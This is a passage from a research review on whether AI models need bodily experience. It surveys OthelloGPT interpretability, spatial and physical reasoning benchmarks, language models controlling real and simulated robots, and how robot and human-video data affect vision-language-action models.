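A network can track the board without having learned the rules in the compact form a person would write down. Lin, Schonbrun and colleagues argued in *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (2024) that the Othello network combines many small rules, each concerned with a few squares. For example, if someone has just played A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, then B4, C4 and D4 probably belong to the opponent. This rule is sometimes wrong, and later layers correct the error. The researchers also found 610 neurons that each responded almost perfectly to particular arrangements of discs that make one move legal, and others that responded mainly to the number of moves played. They could not rule out that the network also had a single general procedure.

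Singh and colleagues later automated the search for such neurons in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025). They fitted a small decision tree to each neuron and found that the neurons responsible for the trapping rule were concentrated in the fifth and sixth layers.

Commenters on Lin and colleagues' post replied that many local rules may be the only practical solution for such a network, because working out the board from a list of moves can take up to 60 sequential steps and the network has only eight layers. An ordinary program for checking legal moves would also look like a collection of unrelated local checks if a machine ran all the checks at once.

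Whether the rules hold up in unusual situations matters more for the physical world. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) summarises a later study by Vafa and colleagues that tested this with Othello. A network trained on real championship games produced mostly invalid games once the researchers replaced even a small share of its moves with other legal ones. It also treated the same board differently depending on which moves had led to it. A network trained on random games did not have this problem. Both networks learned passively from other players' moves, but the random games covered positions that experts avoid. Written descriptions of the physical world probably resemble the championship games, since people mostly describe what they find worth mentioning. This is a reason to expect text to teach fragile physical rules, although the experiment suggests that broader passive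 data could fix them.

Cao and colleagues reported their own results in November 2026 for the network trained on random games. They measured the total probability it assigned to illegal moves, rather than checking only whether its top choice was legal. That probability rose through the game but reached only 7.1% by the last move they tested. Linear probes could also distinguish legal moves from illegal ones, and moves onto occupied squares from moves that failed to trap any discs.

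Vafa and colleagues designed a more general test in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025). They repeatedly train a model a little further on small artificial datasets that obey a known law, then examine how it extends each pattern to new cases. If the model has learned the law, its predictions should obey that law too. They reported that a model trained on planetary orbits predicted the orbits well but did not apply Newtonian mechanics when they adapted it to new physics tasks.

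Othello is a favourable case for learning from symbols because the list of moves determines the whole board, whereas a written account of a kitchen leaves out where most things are. *MetaOthello* (Chawla, Hall and Lovato, 2026) notes that similar internal boards appear in networks trained on chess. These experiments refute the general argument that predicting symbols can't produce a model of what the symbols describe, but they don't show how complete that model is when the subject is a kitchen. A later section covers whether different models converge on the same picture of the world.

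### Setting problems with pictures and video

Tests of spatial and physical reasoning come closest to measuring what people mean by physical understanding. They need a human baseline, because a question may be ambiguous or hard. They also need a check on how well a model does without the pictures, because a model can guess that a refrigerator is about 1.8 metres tall using knowledge from text, without measuring anything.

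*Thinking in Space* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) introduced VSI-Bench, a set of more than 5,000 questions about videos that people filmed while walking through indoor spaces. A typical question asks the viewer to imagine standing by the stove, facing the television, and say whether the sofa is to the left, to the right or behind. Answering requires combining views from different moments into a single layout. Other questions ask for sizes and distances in metres.

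The benchmark gives partial credit for numerical answers. It compares the relative error with ten limits, from 50% down to 5% in steps of five percentage points, and the score is the share of limits that the error falls below. If the true distance is 4 metres and the model answers 5, the relative error is 25%. That is below five of the ten limits (50, 45, 40, 35 and 30%), so the answer scores 0.5.

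People averaged 79% on a sample of the questions, while the best model in December 2024, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, scored about 45% on the full set. People were nearly perfect on layouts and directions, but their lead was much smaller on distances and sizes in metres. Having a body evidently does not make someone good at estimating in metres, and a single average may not show this difference between types of question.

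IntPhys 2 (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025) tests intuitive physics with computer-generated clips, some of which show physically impossible events. For example, an object might pass behind a screen and no longer be there when the screen moves away. The clips cover four principles: objects continue to exist, keep their properties, move along continuous paths and do not pass through one another. Matching possible clips with impossible ones prevents a model from succeeding by recognising unusual scenery. People scored almost perfectly, while most of the models scored about 50%, as expected from guessing.

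In another 2025 paper, *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, Garrido, Ballas and colleagues, including LeCun, reported evidence that object permanence doesn't require handling objects. They used V-JEPA, a network that learns by predicting hidden parts of videos in its own internal description rather than pixel by pixel. They showed it pairs of clips and took the one with the larger prediction error as the impossible one. This identified the impossible clip 98% of the time on the original IntPhys, an earlier and simpler test. Versions trained on only about a week of distinct video still did better than chance. V-JEPA learned only by watching video, so a network can learn at least some principles of how objects behave without bodily experience.

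These benchmark scores are from 2024 and 2025. They are probably a poor guide to what current models can do from video, given how quickly scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose during 2026. Anyone who cites a gap on VSI-Bench or IntPhys 2 as evidence that intelligence needs a body needs to run the newest models first, with the same questions and the same number of video frames. The number of frames matters because software often passes a model only one frame per second. An object that vanishes and returns within half a second may then be visible in every frame the model receives, which gives a person watching the full clip an unfair advantage.

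### Finding the cause of a gap

If the newest models still trail people, the cause could be a lack of bodily data, too few images and videos, or a poor image encoder, the network that turns pictures into numbers. Wu and colleagues' result adds the possibility that the model has the knowledge but the test does not bring it out. For each of these causes, a different change should close the gap.

| Possible cause | What to change | Result that would support it |
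|---|---|---|
| The test does not bring out the knowledge | Give some practice in the test's format, using different content | The gap closes on new questions |
| Poor image encoder | Replace the pictures with an exact written list of objects, positions and sizes | The gap closes with no further training |
| Too few images and videos | Train copies on increasing amounts of passive video | The error keeps falling towards the human level |
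| No bodily data | Add recordings of a body's forces and movements | The error falls below a floor that more video could not lower |

Replacing the video with a written list of coordinates is the simplest way to separate seeing from reasoning, and researchers use a similar swap when language models control robots. If a model can say where the sofa is from the list but not from the video, its spatial reasoning is good enough and the problem is in what it gets from the video. A linear probe on the encoder's output can help locate the problem. If the probe can recover the distance to the sofa, the encoder has kept the information and a later part of the model has failed to use it. If neither a linear probe nor a more flexible one can recover it, the encoder has probably discarded it, and a better encoder might be enough without any new experience.

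To tell whether a model lacks enough video or lacks bodily data, researchers need to measure its error rate at several amounts of video. Suppose a model makes 40% errors with some amount of passive video, 30% with twice as much, 25% with four times as much and 22.5% with eight times as much. Each doubling removes half of the remaining distance to 20%, so the error rate is approaching 20%, and more of the same video will not bring it down to a human rate of 5%. From the first two measurements alone, researchers could not distinguish this curve from one approaching zero.

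Even a clear floor does not show that a body is the missing ingredient, because the videos may all be of the wrong kind. Robot recordings would add new camera angles and close views of objects as well as forces and movements. The comparison therefore needs two copies of the model trained on the same robot footage, with only one also receiving the records of force and movement. If both improve equally, the robot helped only by supplying useful video. The learning claim gains support only if the copy with the force and movement records gets below the floor on questions that people can answer without touching anything, and the other copy does not.

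## Putting a model in charge of a robot it was not trained on

The most direct test of the control claim is to connect a model to a robot and see what it can do. Many groups did this in 2026 and reported success rates from zero to above 90%, sometimes with the same model. Much of that spread comes from how the testers set up their experiments.

### Setting up the test

Nearly all of these tests run the model in the same loop as a software agent, except that the model receives camera images and readings such as the position of the robot's hand, and a robot carries out its commands. The loop ends when the model reports that it has finished or runs out of steps. The simulator's rules or a human judge then determines whether the task succeeded, because models often report success too early.

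The choice of robot matters partly because the model takes time to compute each command. An arm bolted to a table or a robot on wheels stays put during that time, but a humanoid that gets no commands falls over.

The control interface determines how much of the work the model does itself.

| Control interface | What the model sends | What does the rest | Does bodily experience come in from outside the model? |
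|---|---|---|---|
| Joint control | A force or angle for each joint | The motors | No |
| Hand control | A position and angle for the robot's hand | Geometry software that works out the joint angles | No |
| Programming | Code that reads sensors and moves the robot | The program, which runs without the model | Only if the code calls trained networks |
| Training a controller | A reward and training settings | A network that practises in a simulator | Yes, from a simulated body |
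| Supervising a controller | Orders such as "forward", or corrections to proposed movements | A network that has already trained on robot data | Yes |

Testing the control claim also requires a human baseline, a person operating the same robot remotely, but few groups include one. They usually compare the model with vision-language-action models, which have trained on recordings of robots doing similar tasks. That comparison shows whether a general model can replace a specialised one, but a general model could beat every specialised one and still be much worse than a person.

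Finally, a simulator can pause while the model thinks. This shows what the model could do if it were faster, which is useful to know, but it also removes one of the main difficulties of having a body, which is having to act while the world keeps changing.

### Anthropic's test of twelve models

In *Claude plays robotics*, Berman, Ilie and colleagues (July 2026) tested twelve models from five developers. They did the work at Anthropic, which was therefore testing its own models against its rivals'. They gave every model the same prompts and said they would publish the code, but they also chose the tasks and the scoring.

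The models were tested on simple balancing games, a simulated robot dog with 12 joints, a simulated humanoid with 29, a simulated arm, and a real robot dog. A composite score, which averages the normalised results for everything except the navigation tasks, rose from 0.115 for Claude Opus 4 to 0.389 for Claude Mythos Preview. The score is not a success rate, and it combines interfaces on which the models did well with others on which they nearly always failed.

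The humanoid was the hardest robot to control. Keeping a legged robot upright takes about 83 decisions a second, and without extended reasoning the models made only 0.2 to 0.4, which is 200 to 400 times too slow. Berman and colleagues therefore paused the simulator between decisions, but still no model got the humanoid to stand up from a collapsed position. The models did better with the robot dog. Three of the Claude models wrote Python controllers, containing no recorded robot data, that balanced it for nearly two seconds. But when the dog could start on its back, Claude Opus 4.6 never got it to stand.

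The arm test used LIBERO, a set of simulated kitchen tasks such as putting a plate on a stove. The model chose each small movement of the hand and then received new pictures and force readings. The simulator did not pause in this test. Success rates ranged from 0 to 5.5% depending on the model, and the best model succeeded in 11 of 200 trials. Newer models often reached and touched the right object, but a task has several stages and a mistake in any of them can ruin it. As with the ten-digit answers discussed earlier, full success can therefore stay rare while the separate skills improve, and then rise quickly.

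Berman and colleagues gave Mythos Preview a red cross that it could move around the picture from the hand's camera to find out what object was at that point and how far away it was. On ten of the tasks, this raised the model's success rate from 6% to 32% (from 3 to 16 successes in 50 trials). Colour-coded maps of distance, which contain much the same information for the whole picture, hardly helped. So part of the model's difficulty was in finding out exactly where things were, and once it had the distance, it could often do the rest. A defender of the control claim could reply that judging distances from a picture is one of the things a body teaches, which may be true, but a depth camera can also supply those distances.

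They also ran a version of the swap described in the previous section, replacing the pictures with descriptions written by another model. Older Claude models did better with the descriptions. Opus 4.6 and 4.7 did slightly worse, so those two models were getting something from the pictures that the descriptions left out.

#### Supervising a trained controller

In another set of tests, MolmoAct, a vision-language-action model, proposed each movement of the arm, and the language model could accept, edit or replace it. Every language model succeeded far more often this way than when it controlled the arm directly. However, on the 40 standard tasks, which were familiar to MolmoAct, every pairing did worse than MolmoAct alone. Mythos Preview fell further below MolmoAct's success rate than Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 did, because it overruled good proposals too often.

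Berman and colleagues then made up three new tasks in the same kitchens, none of which MolmoAct could complete. Opus 4, Opus 4.1 and GPT-5.4 kept accepting its proposals about as often as before. The newer Claude models accepted far fewer, and Mythos Preview solved a substantial share of the tasks. There were only 36 trials for each model, but the newer Claude models seem to have some ability to foresee roughly what an arm will do, which a model needs in order to reject bad movements and accept good ones.

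For navigation, the models steered the dog through a trained walking controller, sending only speeds and turns. The best score on a set of eleven tasks was 54 out of 100. Every model did better when given the robot's compass heading, which suggests that the models had trouble keeping track of which way it was facing. On a real robot dog, no model completed a loop of an office corridor. They made mistakes that a better gait would not have prevented. Some walked past openings, or carried on as if they had turned a corner when they hadn't. Grok 4.1 Fast saw its target reflected in a glass door and charged at the door until someone stopped the robot.

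The models learned during the tests, at least over short periods. In the simple balancing games, older and newer models mostly did about equally well on their first attempts, and the newer ones pulled ahead on later attempts by changing what had failed. This is bodily experience, but it amounts to only a few minutes and is lost when the session ends. When Berman and colleagues deleted all but the first ten turns and the last few, most models did no worse, so they were relying mainly on what had just happened.

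### GPT-5.1 and the toy penguin

A much smaller study used a robot that is easier to control. In *Embodied GPT-5.1*, Spinelli and Martins (2026) connected GPT-5.1 to a small two-wheeled robot at the University of São Paulo. The model saw one low-resolution picture at a time and could drive forward, reverse or turn by a chosen amount. Its first task was to find a toy penguin and touch it, and it succeeded in four of five trials. In the fifth, the robot got stuck on a table leg it could not feel. The second task was to knock the penguin over. The model succeeded in two trials, found the penguin but did not topple it in one, and never found it in the other two.

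Some of the model's behavior was impressive. In one run, the robot drove forward and the penguin, which had been slightly to the left, went out of view. The model reasoned that the penguin must now be off to the left and turned that way. In another run, it hit the penguin, backed away to see whether the toy had fallen, and hit it again because it was still standing. It also made an odd mistake when it lost sight of the penguin, going after a different one it noticed across the room.

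Spinelli and Martins conclude that their results challenge the view that physical understanding requires a body. Five trials give only a rough estimate of the success rate. At the usual 95% level, four successes out of five are compatible with a true rate from 28% to 99%, and two out of five with a rate from 5% to 85%. Without a baseline, we also don't know how a simple program that turns towards anything penguin-coloured would have done. They also assume that GPT-5.1 trained only on text and images. The study does show that a model with little or no robot training can steer a slow wheeled robot well enough to do something useful. The robot waited for every decision and could not fall over, and its own electronics ran the motors.

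### Models that write the robot's program

A model that is too slow to control all of a robot's movements can write a program that controls them. The idea goes back to Code as Policies, a 2022 system in which a language model wrote Python that called functions for seeing and moving. The models of the time were poor programmers and got no feedback when their programs failed. Current coding agents can run their code on the robot or in a simulator and revise it when it fails. Their weights don't change as they do this, so whatever they learn goes into the program or their notes.

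An agent's success depends heavily on the functions it starts with. CaP-X, a 2026 framework, tested twelve leading models with ready-made functions at several levels. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (Gao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports its main finding as a sharp fall in success when the human-designed functions are removed.

In *Make Code as Policy Great Again*, Ge, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had the agents write the functions too. Claude Fable 5.1, guided by a person in ordinary language, wrote and tested a set of tools, most of them reusable. One call to the pick-and-place tool approaches an object, grips it, carries it, puts it down and backs away. A second model then looked at the scene, chose a tool, saw the result and chose again. The researchers tested four models on five simulated two-armed tasks from the RoboDojo robot benchmark, with five attempts per task. The models succeeded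 in 18 of 100 attempts when they positioned the fingertips themselves, and in 53 of 100 with the tools.

About half of that gain came from one task, swapping blocks, for which the tools included a procedure close to the task itself. Excluding that task, the rates were 22.5% and 42.5%. To check whether the tools alone explained the improvement, Ge and colleagues had two of the models write a complete program in advance, using the same tools, and then run it without looking again. This succeeded in 12 of 50 attempts, compared with 28 of 50 when the models decided what to do after every call. So seeing what happened and reacting to it helped a lot, even though the models were only choosing among the tools provided.

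The study also has something close to the human baseline that the control claim needs. A person using the same tools through a screen succeeded in 23 of 25 attempts. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, succeeded in 15 of 25, or 60%. That is slightly higher than the 58.1% scored by the best trained policy on the public leaderboard, though under a different protocol. The person may have known the tools well, which would make the comparison a little unfair.

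The most telling test was folding clothes, in which the tool did all the moving and the operator only had to point to where to pinch the shirt and where to drop it. With the final version of the tool, the four models succeeded in 5 of 40 attempts, while the person succeeded in 4 of 5. Most of GPT-6 Astra's and Opus 5.5's failures began with a pinch at the tip of the sleeve, where the fingers closed on nothing. Pointing at a picture is not a physical skill, so this result comes closer than most robot results to being evidence for the learning claim. However, it covers only one task and one person, and a model might learn where to pinch from enough videos of people folding laundry.

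#### Comparison with trained policies

*MotorMind* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a vision-language model controls the robot's movements more directly. The model makes a plan and sends commands such as "move forward by 12.20mm". While the arm moves, another copy of the model watches for mistakes and can cancel the remaining commands. Li, Song and colleagues mostly used Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, which is fast but not especially capable. They tested the system on LIBERO-PRO, which repeats the LIBERO kitchen tasks with changes to the wording, the objects, their positions or the task itself.

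| System | Trained on these kitchen tasks? | Original tasks | Changed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| MolmoAct2, a vision-language-action model | Yes | 100% | 62.9% |
| π0.5, a vision-language-action model | Yes | 98.3% | 63.3% |
| Four vision-language-action models, including those two | No | 0% | 0 to 0.8% |
| CaP-X coding agent | No | 13.3% | 19.2% |
| MotorMind with Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | No | 66.7% | 53.8% |
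| MotorMind with GPT-6 Sol | No | 83.3% | not reported |

Policies that had trained on the tasks did far better on the original versions and took about 6 seconds to MotorMind's 223, but they lost most of their advantage when something changed. When the task itself changed, the trained policy π0.5 succeeded 23.3% of the time and MotorMind 58.3%. Gao and colleagues offer a reason. They trained a policy on LIBERO without showing it the instructions, and it still succeeded in 92.3% of trials, against 96.2% for a copy that saw them. A policy can tell the task from the arrangement of the kitchen, so it can score well by remembering what to do in each one.

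The third row is hard to reconcile with a simple version of the control claim. Those four models had plenty of bodily experience from other robots and scenes but failed almost completely, while a model that had not trained for the job did fairly well. Bodily experience from the wrong situations is evidently not much use by itself. On a real arm, MotorMind placed small objects in a bowl or box in 95% of trials, including trials in which a person moved things partway through.

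Even a model small enough to run on one workstation can do some of this. In *Generalizing Manipulation Skills with a Local Coding Agent*, Talwar, Nijs and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3.8-27B write code for a real arm to play games with children's toys, such as stacking cups and posting shapes through holes. It succeeded in 30 of 45 trials, taking between 3 and 68 minutes. When the agent repeated a task it had just completed, with the objects moved, it took about half as long. But it also had six documents of 182 to 324 lines each, in which the researchers described how to do one example of each game, including the contact forces, the grip height and the mistakes to avoid. So although the model was trained without a body, it had access to what people had learned by using this arm.

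Graph-as-Policy works in a similar way for industrial jobs. Agents connect ready-made modules for seeing, gripping and planning, test the program in a simulator and repair whichever module fails. According to Lorica (2026), in *I changed my mind about world models*, the result came close to a program built by robotics experts on one benchmark. The same research group also gave a model a short video of a robot wiping ink off a metal bar and had it build the simulation from that. In one trial on the real robot, the arm pushed the bar over because the video did not show how heavy it was. A person could have learned the weight by picking up the bar or by reading it on a label, and that is a large part of why it's hard to find knowledge that only a body can supply.

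### One model, ten different robots

The newest tests mostly use GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested it on all 42 RoboDojo tasks, 50 times each. The model chose where the two robot hands should go, and planning software with no trained network moved the arms there. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 22.5% of trials, more than any of the 40 trained policies on the public leaderboard, the best of which reached 19.3%. However, those policies had not seen the written task descriptions that GPT-6 Astra received. GPT-5.5 scored 0.9% through the same interface, so the interface can't explain the difference between the two models.

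The model's strengths and weaknesses were nearly the reverse of the trained policies'. It arranged blocks to solve an equation in 40% of attempts, which none of the policies ever did. It never inserted tubes into a rack, which the best policy did 59% of the time. On the tasks that need precision, it succeeded 4% of the time, compared with 20% for the best policy on those tasks. Zhou, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control*, found something similar in October. They got 26.9% on RoboDojo, but only 11.1% on new tasks that were simple to understand but required the hand to move and rotate in exactly the right way.

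Even with the same model, the interface matters a great deal. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) used GPT-6 Astra on RoboDojo in many ways.

| What GPT-6 Astra did | Success on RoboDojo |
|---|---|
| Set the angle of every joint | 9.7% |
| Set the position of the hands | 15.6% |
| Checked and corrected movements proposed by π0.5 | up to 25.8% |
| Set hand positions after studying recorded robot demonstrations | 29.7% |
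| Studied demonstrations and corrected π0.5 | 54.2% |
| Studied demonstrations, with up to ten times as many steps allowed | 81.9% |

On its own, π0.5 succeeded 6.9% of the time, so the combination was much better than either part. The last row does not prove that a language model can control a robot without bodily experience, because GPT-6 Astra had studied recordings of robots doing the same tasks and used them to write itself notes, reference movements and helper programs. That is bodily experience, even though it entered through the model's context and not its weights. Only the first two rows bear on that claim.

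Demonstrations do not always help. Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra a single example of each task, recorded with the objects in a different arrangement. Its success rate fell from 22.9% to 17.9% when the example was given as pictures, and to 12.9% when it was given as a text description. They suggest the model may have copied positions from the example that were wrong for the new scene. The joint team's model, which had many demonstrations and time to prepare, worked out how to adapt them.

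#### Real robots and running clocks

Extra steps do no harm in a simulator, but a real robot can break things. Zhang and colleagues stopped their hardware trials because GPT-6 Astra kept issuing unsafe movements, and some of them damaged equipment. Zhou and colleagues measured a 40% success rate on real robots without any demonstrations.

The joint team tried eight real robots, also without demonstrations, but with instructions that people had written for each machine. Picking up and placing rigid objects worked in 17 of 18 trials, plugging in a connector failed in all 11, and a wheeled robot completed 9 of 23 search tasks. With a pair of many-jointed robot hands, GPT-6 Astra failed in all three attempts to grasp something, then succeeded in all three after a person wrote grasping routines for it. On a humanoid, the model spent about 90% of each run thinking, and a single attempt to handle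 an object took more than an hour. Existing balance software kept the humanoid upright. *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026), by the company Galbot, reports that GPT-6 Astra beat the baseline methods on 13 of 30 humanoid tasks with similar help from trained whole-body controllers, but was poor at controlling finger contacts directly.

The joint team also built a simulated flat in which time keeps passing while the model thinks. Asked to put away groceries, GPT-6 Astra left the refrigerator open for nearly eight minutes while it carried fruit. It kept pushing a tap that it needed to turn, and the sink overflowed. It watched an egg cook and correctly decided to turn off the burner once the egg had set, but the burner went off about 90 seconds too late and the egg burned. These are a few selected episodes, so they don't give a failure rate. They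 show a timing problem that pausing the simulation would hide, since the decision about the egg was right when the model made it.

None of these tests include GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2. GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra differ so much that the newer models may not have the same weaknesses.

### What remains of the control claim

To judge the control claim from these results, we need to know whether the models had any bodily experience and how much of the skill came from the software around them.

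We don't know whether these models were trained on robot data before they were tested. Zhang and colleagues report that they did no fine-tuning on robot data, but that covers only their own evaluation, not OpenAI's earlier training. The jump from 0.9% to 22.5% between two OpenAI models could come from better vision and reasoning, or from training on robot recordings or simulators, and nobody outside the company can tell which. Open-weight models such as Qwen don't solve this, because publishing the weights doesn't reveal the training data. All of these models were certainly trained on robot manuals, programming guides and research papers, some of which describe the benchmarks themselves. Under this report's definitions, that isn't bodily experience, so it can't be used to defend the control claim, but it does mean that the models already had some relevant knowledge.

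Only some kinds of help count against the result. It seems fair to give the model software that converts a hand position into joint angles, because the conversion is just geometry and a person operating the robot remotely would use it too. Trained controllers, demonstrations and a researcher's notes on how hard to grip do count against the result, because they all contain experience that a person or robot got by acting. Without such help, GPT-6 Astra scores roughly 10 to 27% on RoboDojo, depending on the setup, with better results on simple pick-and-place tasks.

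If GPT-6 Astra had no robot data in training, it disproves the crudest version of the claim, that such a model can't control a body at all. It can operate a slow, stationary arm, and GPT-5.1 could probably operate a slow wheeled robot. I would put less weight on Astra's wins over trained policies, because those policies are a low bar. But the control claim is only that such a model can't control a body competently, and these results don't refute that. Where a person was also tested, the person won easily, by 23 of 25 to 15 of 25 on the RoboDojo tasks, even though the models had excellent tools.

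It is less clear that a lack of bodily experience causes the remaining gap. Models can't balance a humanoid because they are too slow, and a faster chip would help with that more than bodily experience would. Balance doesn't strictly require learning from a body either, since engineers wrote balance software for robots long before anyone trained a network to do it. Losing track of a corridor or an open refrigerator door looks like a problem with memory and attention. Bodily experience seems most likely to matter for tasks that depend on contact, such as inserting a plug, gripping with many fingers or knowing where a sleeve will hold. The models did badly at these even without time pressure, and they often had no touch sensors, or only crude ones, to detect what had gone wrong.

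## Adding bodily experience to training and measuring the gain

The tests in the previous section put an already trained model in control of a robot. To judge the learning and cost claims, researchers have to change the model's training data. They can train one copy of a model on robot data and another on an equal amount of other data, then test both on nonphysical tasks such as geometry problems or written diagnoses.

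The second copy is necessary because almost any extra training can change a score. Suppose the original model solves 60% of the geometry problems, the copy with robot data solves 64%, and the copy with extra text and video solves 66%. The robot data then helped less than the extra text and video did. To test the cost claim, the two sets of data should also cost the same to collect and train on, which would usually mean far fewer hours of robot recordings than of video.

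Few published experiments come close to this. Developers mostly add robot data to make better robots, and test general ability only to see whether the new data has reduced it. Their results are still informative, but they are easier to interpret if you know how the models work.

### How a vision-language-action model is built

Most vision-language-action models begin as vision-language models. Developers train them on demonstrations, usually recordings of a person operating a robot remotely, to predict the operator's next movements from the camera images and the instruction. Because language models output words, they must be adapted to produce the numbers a robot needs.

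RT-2, a Google DeepMind model from 2023, learned to predict robot movements as it would predict text. Its developers divided the range of each quantity the robot controls, such as how far the hand moves left or right, into 256 steps, so that one movement became a short string of whole numbers. If a hand can move up to 10 centimetres either way, each step covers about 0.8 millimetres. PaLM-E, a Google model from earlier the same year, took in camera images, robot readings and text, and wrote a higher-level plan in words for separately trained controllers to carry out.

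Many newer systems add a separate action module, a smaller network that reads the language model's activations and outputs a whole sequence of movements. Developers often train it by a method called flow matching. They take a demonstrated sequence of movements *a* and an equally long list of random numbers *ε*, and mix them using a random *t* between 0 and 1:

*x* = (1 − *t*)*ε* + *ta*

The module receives *x*, *t* and the activations, and is trained to predict *a* − *ε*, the direction from the noise to the real movement. To run a robot, it starts from random numbers and follows its predictions in small steps until it reaches a movement. π0.5, one of the trained policies in the previous section, learns with both methods, as Kareer, Pertsch and colleagues (2025) explain in *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models*.

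In *EgoScale*, Zheng, Niu and colleagues (2026) trained a robot-control model in three stages. The first stage used 20,854 hours of video, mostly from head-worn cameras in homes, flower shops, repair shops and other workplaces. Software estimated how each person's wrists and fingers moved and converted the finger positions into angles for a robot hand with 22 joints. The whole network, including the language model, learned to predict these movements. In the second stage, people and a robot did similar tabletop tasks in front of matching cameras, which added about 50 hours of human data and only 4 hours of robot data. The researchers froze the vision-language part during this stage and updated only the vision encoder and the action module. In the third stage, the model trained on robot demonstrations of the task itself, usually 100 of them.

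For the learning claim, it matters which weights training changes. If developers freeze the language model and train only the action module, the part that answers geometry questions can't learn anything from bodily experience. *Bring Back Language to Actions* (2026) notes that some developers do this to protect language ability, although it limits how well the model can adapt to controlling a robot.

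### What web data and human video do for robots

RT-2's main result was that knowledge from the web carried over to robots. In situations that its robot data didn't cover, it succeeded in 62% of trials, compared with 32% for RT-1, Google's previous robot model. RT-2 was also a far larger network, so the web data may not explain the whole difference. *Embodied-R1.5* (June 2026) attached a small action module to a vision-language model trained on embodied reasoning. The resulting model skipped the usual large-scale training on robot movements and scored 92.4% on a simulated test with a Google robot, compared with 72.7% for π0.5.

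Text and web images rarely show exactly how a hand should move, and several groups have turned to first-person video for that. Zheng and colleagues trained versions of their model on between 1,000 and 20,000 hours of it, then gave each version the same robot demonstrations. The average score on five tasks, including sorting cards and unscrewing bottle caps, rose from 0.30 to 0.71, where 1 means completing every task. They fitted the error in predicting human movements with a simple formula:

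*L* = 0.024 − 0.003 ln *D*

The paper defines *D* as the number of hours, but that would make the error negative at 20,000 hours, so *D* is presumably in thousands of hours. The error then falls from 0.024 at 1,000 hours to 0.015 at 20,000. Each doubling of the video removes about 0.002, so equal improvements need ever larger amounts of video. The fitted line reaches zero at about 3 million hours, so the actual trend has to flatten before that.

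Other groups also found that training on human video improved robot performance. *GigaWorld-Policy-0.6* (2026) held the robot data fixed and added human video in four steps up to 7,831 hours, and success on four real-robot tasks rose at every step. In *Motus2* (2026), a model trained without human video failed every trial on five tasks that use the fingers, such as screwing in a light bulb. With the video, it succeeded in 51% of trials, and adding an intermediate stage of robot training raised that to 84%.

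Human video may be better than robot data at the same number of hours. In *HumanScale*, Ma, Bi and colleagues (2026) trained one model on 5,000 hours of human video and another on 5,000 hours of robot recordings, then trained both on the same 1,500 robot demonstrations. On tasks from those demonstrations, the two models had similar errors in predicting robot movements, at 0.0067 and 0.0071. On 25 new tasks, the model pretrained on human video had an error of 0.0204. The model pretrained on robot data had an error of 0.0254, about the same as with far fewer hours of robot data. Ma and colleagues attribute the difference to the greater variety of human video, since robots mostly repeat scripted tasks in a few laboratories. They also report that the model pretrained on human video had success rates on a real robot 52.5 and 90 points higher than a model with neither kind of pretraining. They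 did not make that comparison with the model pretrained on robot data, so the only evidence of an advantage over robot data is the prediction errors.

In November, Yuan, Guo and colleagues (2026) found a limit to the gain from human video in *EgoStudy*. They also kept the robot data fixed, and increased the human video from 1% to 100% of about 1,850 hours. The error in predicting where the wrist would go fell by 10 to 20%, but the errors for wrist rotation and fingertips showed no consistent decline. On simulated kitchen tasks, their vision-language-action model's success rate rose from 38.3% to 43.8%. With 240 trials each at the smallest and largest amounts of video, the standard error of that difference is about 4.5 points, so chance could explain it, although a second type of model improved by a similar amount. A head camera may show where a hand goes much better than how the fingers press,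 which would explain the finger result. But Zheng and colleagues, with eleven times as much video, got much worse results when they left the finger movements out of the training, so perhaps Yuan and colleagues had too little video.

These results count against the idea that a robot can learn only from its own body, since the models learned a good deal from human hands. They count less against the control claim, because every model still needed robot demonstrations before it could do the tasks.

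Kareer and colleagues, most of them at Physical Intelligence, the company that makes the robot model π0.5, asked when such a model can learn from watching people. They gave π0.5 three to five hours of human video per task, showing something that was missing from its robot data. In one case, the robot had learned to put eggs in cartons, and the video showed people sorting them by colour. Sorting accuracy rose from 57% to 78%, and success at tidying a spice rack in an unfamiliar home rose from 32% to 71%. The human video helped only if the model had already trained on varied robot data, and didn't help when the model had none of that data or only a quarter of its variety.

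Bodily experience made it possible to learn more from watching. Supporters of the learning claim would hope for this result, but all of the tests were physical. A more telling experiment would train a model with bodily experience and its twin without it on instructional videos, then compare their scores on a written exam.

Meta's V-JEPA 2, from 2025, learned from watching and from acting in separate stages. The main network learned from more than a million hours of video, in the same way as the V-JEPA network described earlier. Meta then froze it and trained a second network, on less than 62 hours of robot recordings, to predict how a scene would change after a given movement. Robot arms in two laboratories picked up and placed objects by using these predictions to compare possible movements before making one. Video had supplied almost all of the knowledge, but the few hours of acting were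 still necessary, because a video of someone moving a cup doesn't show what a particular motor command will do. Because the main network was frozen, the robot data could not have improved its general understanding, so this design can't test the learning claim.

### What robot training does to general ability

In the other direction, studies most often find that training on robot data damages a model's general abilities. *TwinBrainVLA* (2026) reports that after the vision-language model Qwen3-VL was trained only on robot recordings, its score on POPE, a test that asks whether a particular object is in a picture, fell from 88.87% to 0.04%. Guessing would score around half because the answers are yes or no, so a score near zero suggests that the model had stopped giving usable answers, which is different from no longer recognising objects. *LangForce* (2026) describes a standard robot-trained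 model that could no longer hold a coherent conversation, even when given only text.

A language model trained further on robot demonstrations can lose some of its language ability, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. This training rewards only the right next movement, so it changes weights that the model needed for language, and nothing in the training corrects those changes. Training the same model only on weather records would probably do similar harm. The losses therefore don't show whether bodily experience helps thinking.

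Developers have tried to prevent the damage in several ways, with mixed results.

- They can mix ordinary questions about images and text into the robot training. *Qwen-VLA* (2026) used 3.4% of its training tokens for this, and *Mind to Hand* (2025) reports that mixing preserved general ability. But in *TwinBrainVLA*, an equal mixture of the two kinds of data failed to prevent the loss.
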